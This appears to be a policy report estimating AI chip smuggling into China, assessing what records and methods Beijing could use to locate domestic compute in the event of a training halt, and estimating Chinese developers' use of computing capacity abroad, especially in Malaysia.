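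No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch's assumed rate draws on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Its researchers expect investigators to detect chip smuggling more often than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

Applying one detection rate to every case probably biases the estimate upwards, because a scheme worth billions of dollars is much easier to notice than a student's luggage. If investigators had already found every scheme as large as the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, and a quarter of the rest, the simplified calculation would give only about 225,000 H100e. But other large cases may be under investigation without the public knowing. US officials put a hold on shipments to Super Micro's suspicious customer long before prosecutors filed charges.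 The Commerce Department's work on Megaspeed stopped in late 2025 after the Justice Department asked for a pause, even though Commerce had enough evidence to proceed, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. The Commerce Department says it enforces the rules strictly as written.

Epoch's second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. About 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. For the months of the H20 ban, the model allows for dealers as big as Gate of the Era. Epoch also assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and that users arrange the rest themselves. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

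Epoch's headline figure of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, is an average of the two models with more weight on the first. Averaging makes the interval narrower than either model's. The narrower interval would be fully justified if the models' errors were unrelated, but both models use some of the same news reports, and Epoch warns that the same chips may appear in both.

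Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own factories. Smuggled chips would then be about 35% of the total at the median, 20% at the low end of the interval and nearly 60% at the high end.

Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025.

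| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| H100e through 2025 | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips because Epoch assumes smugglers brought in more powerful chips, with fewer A100s in 2024 and more Blackwells in 2025. The estimates' rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took much of its dealer model from CNAS, so a mistake about the number or size of dealers in 2024 would affect all three.

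US officials gave a much lower number in the summer of 2025, when they thought only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). By November 2026 officials believed the trade was worth billions of dollars, which is hard to reconcile with so few chips.

Later public claims do not replace Epoch's figure. Benzinga reports that in May 2026 the investment firm Culper Research alleged that Chinese demand accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's AI computing revenue in its latest financial year. Culper was betting that Nvidia's share price would fall, and its figure combines diverted chips with sales to Southeast Asian intermediaries, whose machines may never enter China. C4ADS did not estimate a total, though it thinks its own counts are almost certainly too low.

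Smuggling may have risen or fallen in 2026. Investigators have disrupted several large operations, and Nvidia said in November that it would require overseas buyers to use software that tracks its chips' location. But smugglers can still profit from the high price of H200 servers on the mainland.

### Smuggled does not mean hidden from Beijing

Dealers can advertise these chips because selling them is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI notes. Smugglers' best-documented efforts at secrecy are aimed at Americans. In one US case, an alleged smuggler warned his partner in encrypted messages not to mention China, according to TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown*.

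Some of the chips appear in Chinese government procurement records. C4ADS found contracts dated from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 in which universities and research institutes in Beijing, Shanghai and several other cities bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* explains that sellers often bundled the chips into large orders for many products, which makes them harder for US regulators to spot.

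One buyer, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, bought four A100s for a communications management system. It is the MIIT think tank that calculated how much of China's AI computing sits idle, and it is very unlikely to be hiding chips from its own ministry. Some of the 56 chips in this sample may not have been smuggled, since sellers could have imported them before the US restrictions and kept them in stock. That wouldn't affect whether Beijing can see them, but 56 chips are a tiny sample.

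Units of the Chinese military sought Nvidia hardware in about 500 of 3,800 public procurement records from 2019 to 2025, according to New York Times findings summarised by Tom's Hardware. Some of those requests predate the US controls, and a request does not prove that chips were delivered. The military's leaders would know about any chips that did arrive, but the civilian ministries that would probably enforce a halt might not.

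Loan records describe larger holdings. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a late November 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says two companies installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. It reports that one company pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan. The other described a Blackwell server when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm wholly owned by a Shanghai government agency. It also disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips.

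An earlier Bloomberg report described 193 servers, worth 485 million yuan ($73 million), that a third company had pledged in January 2025 to secure financing. Of these, 52 were Super Micro machines with H100 or H200 chips. Another 22 were Dell machines with H800s that Aperia had originally bought, according to an anonymous source in El Financiero's *Empresa de Alice Huang tenía chips Nvidia prohibidos en China* (2026). Local media filmed government officials inspecting the data centre in March 2025, so the building was plainly not a secret, but the footage does not establish that anyone looked inside the servers.

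Chinese law requires companies to enter details of such financing in a database run by the central bank's credit agency. The New York Times used these filings to trace nearly 400 servers with restricted chips, 28 of them with Blackwells, to companies in Shanghai, Inner Mongolia and Anhui province. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026) explains that the filings list serial numbers for "AI high-performance servers" without naming Nvidia, and that the reporters looked up those numbers on the manufacturers' websites. A Chinese official could do the same, because these servers are recorded in the database even though, if the reports are right, they were smuggled.

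The filings are good evidence that the servers are in China, but not of who broke US law to get them there. All the companies have ties to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, or to her family, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the Shanghai site. Super Micro says it complied with US law and did no business with the companies. Gigabyte, which made the rack of Blackwells, says it follows all applicable laws and is looking into the New York Times' findings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them to China.

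Some local governments have approved data centres designed around chips that could not legally be imported from the United States. In the last quarter of 2024, officials in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 projects whose developers planned to use more than 115,000 H100s and H200s. About 70% of the computing power was to go into one government-backed complex in Yiwu county, in Xinjiang. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that the developers named the chips in their permit documents.

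These plans do not show that the developers obtained the chips, however, and people familiar with the black market doubted that any network could smuggle so many. By June 2025 at least seven of the projects were under construction or had won contracts to supply AI computing. The permits are still useful evidence because developers who feared punishment in China would not have told officials which chips they intended to buy.

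All this evidence is biased toward chips whose owners were willing to disclose them. Reporters and researchers find chips in Chinese records, but an owner who wants to hide a cluster does not borrow against it or buy it through a public tender. The filings prove that owners have disclosed some smuggled chips to the authorities, but they don't show how many others the authorities don't know about.

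### Why owners might start hiding chips

China's import rules have given chip owners new reasons for secrecy since the autumn of 2025. Deceiving customs officers is illegal in China, though selling a smuggled chip may be legal. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that customs officers had begun strict checks on chip shipments at major ports. The checks first targeted the China-specific Nvidia chips that regulators had told companies to stop buying, and later expanded to smuggled high-end chips. Anyone who brings an H200 into the mainland without one of Beijing's case-by-case import licences now has to hide it from both the Chinese and US governments, at least at the border.

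One earlier shipment suggests that an importer needed to conceal little from Chinese officials. In May 2025, the company that later disclosed the 32 H200 servers received $11 million of equipment from Malaysia at Shanghai's Pudong airport. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis" but gave the product code for computing servers and a price of about $264,000 each, far too much for a chassis. The price fits servers with H100s or H200s, and the shipment would have been about 42 machines. An official who checked the code against the price could have guessed what they were. The false description may have been meant to mislead people outside China who search trade records by keyword.

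Stricter checks should reduce the number of smuggled chips but make the remaining ones harder to find. The checks came too late to affect most of Epoch's total of 660,000 H100e. If smugglers spread their 2025 shipments evenly over the year, about four-fifths of that total arrived before October, while importers had much less to fear from Beijing. Owners of those chips could still have a reason to hide them if their data centre received state money, because regulators have ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

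Even so, the Shanghai companies kept disclosing Blackwells after the rules became stricter, one in late 2025 and the other in November 2026. Their lenders wanted collateral, and the companies evidently thought the loans were worth the risk of exposure. A halt order would make disclosure riskier, since inspectors could use the filings to find the machines. But the owners could not easily erase the entries already in the central bank's database.

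### Who holds the chips, and in what quantities?

The public record identifies the holders of only a small fraction of the smuggled chips. If the nearly 400 servers in the loan filings hold eight chips each, they contain about 3,200 chips, less than 1% of Epoch's estimate of the total smuggled. That would be an average of around 1,000 for each of the three companies, enough for serious research but far too few to train a leading model. The companies probably own other servers that they have not pledged as collateral.

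Dealers' accounts suggest that many buyers are smaller. One told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. A broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, and Epoch credits him with 2,400 chips in its database. A cluster of 250 H100s needs about 350 kilowatts, which a factory could supply without attracting much attention.

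Larger clusters may exist. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek has 50,000 Nvidia chips, including 10,000 H100s. If that is right, some of the most capable smuggled hardware in the country belongs to a company whose investors provincial authorities reportedly screen. The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations involve enough chips for several clusters of that size, but brokers may have divided the shipments among hundreds of buyers. No published source reports how much of the smuggled compute is in large clusters, and that amount matters more for a halt on training than the total.

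The hidden share can only be estimated roughly, from assumptions. Suppose three-quarters of the smuggled compute is in data centres that borrow money, apply for permits or rent machines to the public, and the central authorities have records they could use to find 90% of that compute. Suppose they could also find half of the remaining quarter, which private companies use for themselves. Then a fifth of the smuggled compute would be unregistered. That is about 130,000 H100e, or about 7% of all AI compute in mainland China.

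A more pessimistic case assumes that the smuggled compute is split evenly between the two groups and that the authorities find 80% of the first half but only 25% of the second. Nearly half of the smuggled compute would then be unregistered, or about 310,000 H100e and 17% of the mainland's compute. Neither case counts legally acquired chips that are missing from Beijing's records, such as H20s that a small firm bought through a reseller.

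## What can Beijing see of the computing inside its borders?

How many chips Beijing could find after a halt order depends on its records, both for smuggled chips and for legally bought ones in small private clusters. No Chinese agency is publicly known to have a complete list of the country's AI chips. Several agencies have partial lists compiled for other purposes, such as collecting import duties or saving energy. MIIT is now trying to build a single national ledger of compute.

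### Records that could locate compute

| Record | What it identifies | Who holds it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre or cloud licence | A company and the services it may sell | MIIT and its provincial offices | Companies that use chips only for their own work |
| Project approval | A planned building and its owner, sometimes the chips | Local planners, and the NDRC for large projects | Servers added to existing buildings |
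| Energy review or inspection | A company, a building and its power load | Planning and industry departments | Small sites, and what the power is for |
| Procurement notice | A public buyer, a seller and often a chip model | Public procurement authorities | Private purchases |
| Customs declaration | An importer and a shipment | The customs service | Smuggled or falsely described goods, and later resales |
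| Statistical survey | The number of chips at a site | The NDRC, MIIT, the National Data Administration and local governments | Companies that officials did not ask, and false answers |
| Loan filing | A server, by serial number | The central bank's credit agency | Servers that nobody has borrowed against |

A company needs a telecoms licence to sell data-centre space or cloud computing to the public, but not to run GPUs for its own use. So officials could use licence records to find China Telecom and Alibaba Cloud, but not a hedge fund that trains models in its own server room.

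Energy records are better at identifying buildings. In 2026 MIIT told local authorities to inspect, in principle, every company in a group of energy-hungry industries by the end of 2027. The group includes computing facilities, according to China Electronics News (2026). The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's inspection list, *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单*, gives the operator and building of each data centre, including an AI computing centre for Tencent. But Shanghai's inspectors check equipment such as motors, transformers, fans and pumps, so they could inspect a building full of smuggled GPUs and record only how much electricity it used.

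Officials do not count the smallest sites. In January 2025 Shanghai told operators to enter every centre with more than 100 standard racks in a national registration system, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025). A standard rack draws 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts, enough for about 180 H100s and their cooling. Shanghai's checks on energy limits start at 800 standard racks, according to the commission's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026). That is about 2 megawatts, enough for about 1,400 H100s.

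A room of 100 chips would escape both. A much bigger cluster might too, if its owner counted cabinets instead of converting them to standard racks. For example, 90 cabinets, each with four eight-GPU servers, would hold 2,880 GPUs.

The national survey of April 2025 came closer to counting chips. In Shanghai, the Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization asked companies how many chips each site had on 31 March and what share were Chinese-made. Companies filled in the forms themselves, and the commission warned that it would hold them responsible for errors. It addressed the notice to telecom carriers, cloud companies and firms that run computing infrastructure, so a trading firm with 400 GPUs in a rented room would probably never have received it. The listed items did not include how a company had obtained its foreign chips, so reporting smuggled ones was less risky.

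Officials could learn much more by matching these records. For example, customs files might show that a distributor legally imported 2,000 H20s, and the tax authorities' electronic invoices could then show which companies bought them. But matching takes time, because one agency files by shipment, another by company and another by building. Beijing would need to do most of this work before a halt order, and there is little public evidence that it has done so.

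### The national ledger

MIIT's ledger is the most serious attempt to fill these gaps. China Electronics News (2026) reported in January that the ministry had ordered automated monitoring of compute in all 31 mainland provincial-level regions, and at "key" computing companies, by the end of 2026. The stated purpose was to manage compute more efficiently and match supply with demand. Automatic reports would be more up to date than an annual survey, but an operator could still leave some servers unconnected, and a small private owner is unlikely to count as a key company.

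The ledger relies on the China Computing Power Platform, the system in which Shanghai's operators had to register. The first 10 provincial-level platforms joined it in August 2025, according to *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025). They included Shanghai and Xinjiang but not Guangdong, one of the biggest users of compute. Officials then planned to connect 20 by the end of 2025 and all 31 by 2028, so the January order set a much faster timetable for monitoring than the one for the platform itself.

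Comparing official totals with outside estimates gives a rough check on how much compute the ministry already sees. MIIT put China's AI compute at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, but a Huanqiu report gives only 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024. Compute could not have grown that much in six months, so officials had probably switched from measuring it at 32-bit precision to 16-bit. At 16-bit precision, 788 EFLOPS equals about 800,000 H100e, while outside estimates put the mainland's total at about 1.8 million by the end of 2025. Chips that arrived in the second half of the year would explain part of the difference, and unreported chips could explain more. Both totals are too uncertain to show how much compute goes unreported.

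### The network for sharing compute

MIIT is also linking data centres so that customers can find and rent capacity anywhere in the country. This project overlaps with the ledger but is separate from it. The NDRC had already launched a national computing network in 2021, and Peng Cheng Lab, a research institute owned by the Guangdong provincial government, led part of it with Huawei, according to MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*.

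The current effort is based on MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan on connecting compute. The ministry calls the design "1+M+N", for one national node, M regional nodes and N industry nodes. Li (2026) explains in Securities Daily that regional nodes register compute, schedule its use and monitor data, while industry nodes gather capacity and offer it to customers in their field.

Under the action plan, each resource in the network is to have a unique code describing its owner, industry, location, type and specification. Nodes obtain codes from the national node. The plan describes giving codes to pools of compute, virtual machines and software interfaces, so a code would not necessarily correspond to one physical chip. An official could look up a code and learn that a company in Guizhou offers a certain amount of AI capacity, but not how many GPUs are in the building or which ones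 are switched on.

By September 2026, MIIT had named 17 provincial-level regional nodes. The local branches of the three state carriers will run Guizhou's node with the provincial grid company, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026). This could make a halt easier to carry out, because one of the organisations that would know about the data centres also supplies their electricity.

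The published progress figures count provinces and companies, not how many chips have joined. That number is probably limited, because the network covers only "public" compute, which appears to mean capacity offered to outside customers. Li describes the 1.4 billion chip-hours that customers used in 2025 as public compute, and MIIT's think tank used the same figure to estimate idle capacity. That estimate left out most of China's AI chips, so even a finished network would probably exclude them, including those that ByteDance or Alibaba keep for their own models.

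Joining appears to be voluntary for private companies. The plan calls for the market to lead and the government to promote. In 2026, Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration invited companies to apply as suppliers for the city's platforms, and asked successful applicants to promise to report the type and scale of their compute. Companies also have to apply to run an industry node, according to a March 2026 notice from Shanghai's industry and telecoms regulators. Companies with idle machines may join to find customers, but those with something to hide have little reason to. The state carriers have less choice, since MIIT sent the action plan to them directly, according to the summary in the University of Vienna's Reconnect China database.

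The network is still fragmented. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, MIIT's think tank, wrote in its *算力互联网体系架构研究报告(2025年)* (2026) that users still struggled to find compute and move work onto it. It described the existing networks as industry "strips" and regional "blocks", terms also used for the divided lines of authority in the Chinese state.

Another obstacle is that Nvidia's and Huawei's chips use different software, so Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* casts doubt on whether engineers can combine them into one seamless cloud. The mismatch makes it harder to move jobs between centres but does not stop MIIT from listing the chips.

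### From spare capacity to running jobs

A list of spare capacity for sale is of limited use to an official enforcing a halt, because it leaves out the busiest machines, which matter most. To find a forbidden training run, the official would need to know who is using each machine and roughly what for.

Xiamen has specified how it would collect much of this information. *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) lists the data that computing centres should send to the city's compute scheduling platform. For every AI chip, a centre reports an ID, the brand, the model and the server that contains it. It also reports each customer's name and company registration code, how much Chinese and Nvidia compute the customer used that day, and how heavily the customer's GPUs were used in each hour. The specification is for public pools of compute and does not establish which centres have to connect.

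With data on GPU use and network traffic, officials could make a good guess about what a customer was doing. GPUs that run near full capacity day and night for a month, with heavy traffic between them, are probably training a model. GPUs whose use falls after midnight are more likely to be answering Chinese users. The guess could be wrong, because some companies run large batch jobs overnight on trained models. A dishonest operator could also send false figures.

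A separate electricity meter would be harder to fool. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same moment and then exchange results, so a site's power use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for detecting this rhythm from outside the chips and considers how an operator could hide it. The paper tests the method on simulated power data for lack of real measurements, so its performance in a working data centre is uncertain.

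Even with perfect information, officials could stop a job only by instructing the customer, the operator or the grid company. Under the Xiamen specification, centres send daily figures to the city and receive only confirmation of receipt. A platform that schedules work could refuse new jobs, but a customer with a direct contract could keep using the machines it already rents. The national action plan calls for emergency plans and drills, but these are meant to keep the network running.

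### Finding an undeclared site

To find a computing site that is on no list, Beijing would have to look for physical and human traces. Most published research on this problem concerns international agreements, under which foreign inspectors might have to find sites that a government is hiding. Beijing controls the grid, the police and the telecom carriers in its own territory, so it should be able to find smaller sites than foreign inspectors could.

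How easily a computing site can be detected depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that outsiders can still detect most sites of about 10,000 H100e, which draw roughly 10 megawatts, if the owner is not hiding them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. They caution that the figure comes from a single analysis using open sources, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

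Cooling equipment explains most of the change. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and a 10,000-chip site typically removes it with large water-cooled plants or rows of cooling towers. Such a site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and very few ordinary buildings that size have cooling towers. A 1,000-chip site can use air-cooled machines like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning.

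The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size, including a small university cluster. Four sites are too few to show exactly how small a site the program can detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests using infrared images alongside inspections. These could also reveal an unusually hot building, but not what was heating it.

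Electricity records would be more useful to Beijing than satellites. A large AI site draws roughly the same power day and night, which few offices or shops do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and infer that between about 1,325 and 30,000 exceed 1 megawatt. Even if China had 10,000 of these, its roughly 2,800 counties would average about four each, few enough for local officials to visit within weeks. Officials would also have to check cold stores and factories that run around the clock. But a 100-kilowatt site looks like any other mid-sized commercial customer, and the United States alone has millions of those.

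An owner can make a cluster harder to find by putting it inside a working factory, where officials already expect a large load, or by powering it from a private generator or small dam, which keeps it off the grid company's meters. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore propose monitoring off-grid generation as well as the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that active concealment might hide even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Fuzhou's Party secretary disguised a bitcoin mine that drew enough power for 160,000 H100s, but he controlled the city's statistics.

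Inference is easier to detect from network traffic than training is. A hidden chatbot has to exchange data with its users all day over lines that the state carriers run. Encryption hides the content of that traffic but not its volume or destination. With a training run, the carriers might notice only the initial data transfer, and the owner could avoid even that by bringing in the data on hard drives.

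People and suppliers would probably reveal large sites sooner. Baker and colleagues note that suppliers' records could expose hidden data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. Beijing could order Chinese makers of cooling equipment, transformers and fibre-optic parts to hand over their customer lists. Scher and Thiergart list leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as other sources of evidence. A large site employs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might report it for a reward, while the owner of a small room might need only two people he trusts.

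Large clusters are much easier for Beijing to detect than small ones. A company with 100 H100s in a rented room uses about 140 kilowatts, falls below Shanghai's registration floor and looks from the street like an ordinary air-conditioned office. Officials would probably find it only through a tip, an invoice or a loan filing. A cluster of 50,000 H100s uses about 70 megawatts, needs a high-voltage connection from the grid company and costs well over $1 billion to build. The central government almost certainly knows about any such cluster in China, or could find it within days, unless local officials or the military were protecting it.

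The smallest hidden cluster Beijing can find in practice is probably nearer 1,000 chips than 10,000, because it can compare the grid companies' bills with its list of registered sites. This is a judgement, since nobody has published a test of how well Chinese officials find such clusters. It also assumes that the officials comparing the records want to find them.

### A compulsory chip register

Beijing could reduce its dependence on searches by making every owner register its AI chips. A register would record each chip's serial number, owner and address, and owners would have to report every sale or move. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a register of chip locations. Xiamen's specification suggests that China could collect such data without new technology.

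New chips would be the easiest to track. Huawei could register its chips before they left the factory, and customs officers could hold imported servers until the buyer gave an address. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips works in principle for clusters of any size, though someone could still steal small quantities in transit.

The chips already in China would be much harder to register. Owners of smuggled GPUs might worry that the list would leak to American investigators, and state-funded sites might worry that officials would punish them for using foreign chips. Beijing could offer an amnesty and keep the register secret, much as Shanghai forbade anyone to disclose its 2025 survey data. Some owners would still not register because they would expect it to make a future halt or seizure easier.

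A register would help even if many owners ignored it. Possessing an unregistered chip would become an offence, so an inspector who found one would not have to prove that anyone had used it for training. Banks could refuse to lend against unregistered servers, and dealers would find them harder to resell. But Beijing would have to start the register well before a crisis, because announcing it together with a halt order would give owners an immediate reason to hide their chips.

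### Location checks built into chips

A chip can also help prove its location. In the most common proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a request, and the chip replies with a digital signature that no other device can produce. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Shanghai and the chip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer.

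This location check suits Washington's purpose better than Beijing's. American officials mainly want to know whether a chip is in a forbidden country, while Beijing would want to know which building to visit. The state carriers might be able to trace the chip's response to a particular connection. A chip without an internet connection would not respond, so officials would know that it was missing but not where it was. The check also does not show what the chip is doing.

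Beijing has reacted with suspicion to American proposals of this kind. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in its H20 chip and told it to submit supporting documents. In its public statement, the CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and a claim by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors allowing remote access or control.

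The CAC published no evidence that the H20 contained such a function. It may have believed the allegation or wanted to discourage Chinese firms from buying the chip, since officials began questioning those purchases within weeks. Either way, Beijing is very unlikely to rely on a check whose secret keys an American company holds. The same system would show Washington where smuggled chips were, and a foreign power could use a list of China's largest clusters for sabotage. Nvidia's plan to require overseas buyers to use location software will probably strengthen these objections.

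Beijing could still order Chinese chipmakers to build in a check of their own. It has objected publicly to foreign control, and it already requires companies to report a great deal about their compute to the state. Huawei would find such an order hard to refuse. But most chips already in use in China would lack the check unless their makers could add it through software. For at least several years, a Chinese check would not cover many of the Nvidia chips that are hardest to find.

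## How much computing do Chinese developers use abroad?

Estimates from 2026 suggest that Chinese developers use compute abroad equivalent to about 1 million H100 chips, most of it in Malaysia. That is probably between a fifth and just over a third of all the compute available to them, and it includes many of the best chips they can get. Grid bills, loan filings and chip registers can help Beijing find machines only inside China.

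### Four ways to use chips abroad

A Chinese developer that wants compute abroad can build its own data centre, lease a foreign operator's servers for years, rent cloud servers by the hour, or go through an intermediary.

Alibaba's cloud division runs six data centres in Malaysia, three in the state of Johor and three around Kuala Lumpur, and opened the newest on 19 November 2026, according to the Brazilian news site iG. The Diplomat's *Coded Dependence* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud updates its foreign sites from Hangzhou, its home city, where it keeps the software that runs them.

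Chinese firms have trouble getting the best chips for data centres they own abroad. US export rules treat a Chinese company's subsidiary like its parent, wherever the subsidiary operates, according to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, returned the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The centres that Chinese firms own abroad therefore probably have weaker chips than the centres they lease.

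Under a long lease, a foreign company buys and owns the chips, and the tenant's engineers log in and run their own software. The operator knows who signed the contract but does not normally see what the tenant is computing. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s (about 37,500 H100e), according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. These leases were legal under US law when Carnegie wrote in May 2026, but a US rule issued that November requires licences for most of them.

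Hourly rental suits smaller or shorter jobs. The customer opens an account and pays for servers only while using them. The cloud company knows the name and payment details on the account, but these may not belong to the real user. Carnegie counts at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

A developer may rent capacity from a data centre operator through an intermediary, such as a local cloud firm that resells it or a shell company that the developer set up itself. Eco-Business describes chains of holding companies, registered in places such as the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong, that change with each merger or reorganisation. A data centre's staff may be unable to work out who their customer is.

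| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who holds the login credentials | Who knows the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned data centre | Usually the Chinese firm | The firm's staff, often in China | The firm |
| Long lease | The foreign operator or its investors | The tenant's engineers | The operator |
| Hourly cloud rental | The cloud company | The tenant's engineers, through an account the cloud company can close | The cloud company, if it checks identities |
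| Rental through an intermediary | The operator, the intermediary or an investor | The developer, the intermediary or both | Sometimes only the intermediary |

Sites often combine these arrangements. According to the investment bank Natixis, cited in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, 84% of data centres in Southeast Asia use co-location. In this arrangement, a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. One training run might therefore involve a landlord, a cloud company that owns the servers, a shell company that rents them and a developer in Beijing.

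### One training run in Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report (Huang and Lin, 2025), gives the most detailed public account of an offshore training run but does not name the Chinese developer.

In July 2024 the developer started using a Malaysian data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors audited the end users of chips more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

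Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data left the country. In early March 2025, four of them flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers split up the drives to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs, whereas on a trip the year before they had packed them all together.

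They flew because they thought sending the data over the internet could take months. At 100 megabits per second, the speed of a good household connection, 80 terabytes would take about 74 days. A large company could pay for a much faster line, so not every developer needs hard drives to move this much data.

In Malaysia the engineers loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips, or about 2,400 GPUs if each server held eight. DeepSeek reported training V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which are about as fast as H100s at arithmetic. A cluster of this size was therefore enough to train a strong model by the standards of the time, although developers now use much larger ones for their leading models.

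The engineers returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. Even if a developer had to fly its training data out, it could send 300 gigabytes of results home in less than seven hours over an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second.

Timing would matter a great deal in a halt. In February 2025 the engineers and data were still in China, where officials could have stopped the project by visiting one office. By mid-March the data and four people who knew how to use it were in Malaysia, at a data centre whose formal customer was a Malaysian company.

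The Malaysian government said in June 2025 that it was checking the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The case may not be typical, since large developers have permanent capacity abroad and do not need to carry data there in suitcases. But Huang and Lin also found a Beijing technology firm that had taken over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company.

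Even the owner of the chips can be from outside the AI business. Huang and Lin describe a fund that bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data centre after finding customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia. One investor, a director of a Malaysian family office, put in $5 million. He said the fund had told him to move quickly "before the rules tighten up".

### Estimates of the total

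Nobody outside the companies involved can count offshore compute directly. Cloud providers and data-centre developers rarely identify their customers or say how much each one uses, and Chinese firms disclose very little, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted in an October 2026 study. Researchers have instead added up reported deals, worked out how much capacity is available to rent, or tracked construction at particular sites.

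IFP estimated China's compute by adding up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. According to iG, it estimated that remote access would supply 24% of the total by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027. Three-quarters of the foreign data centres were in Southeast Asia. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that rented compute would grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, while the total would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million.

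Natixis cites the same IFP study for 23% in 2026 and 32% in 2027, with about two-thirds of the rental demand in Southeast Asia. The rounded quantities give 22% and 32%, so rounding could explain the small difference in the totals. IFP made its forecast before the new US rule, so its 2027 figure may now be much too high.

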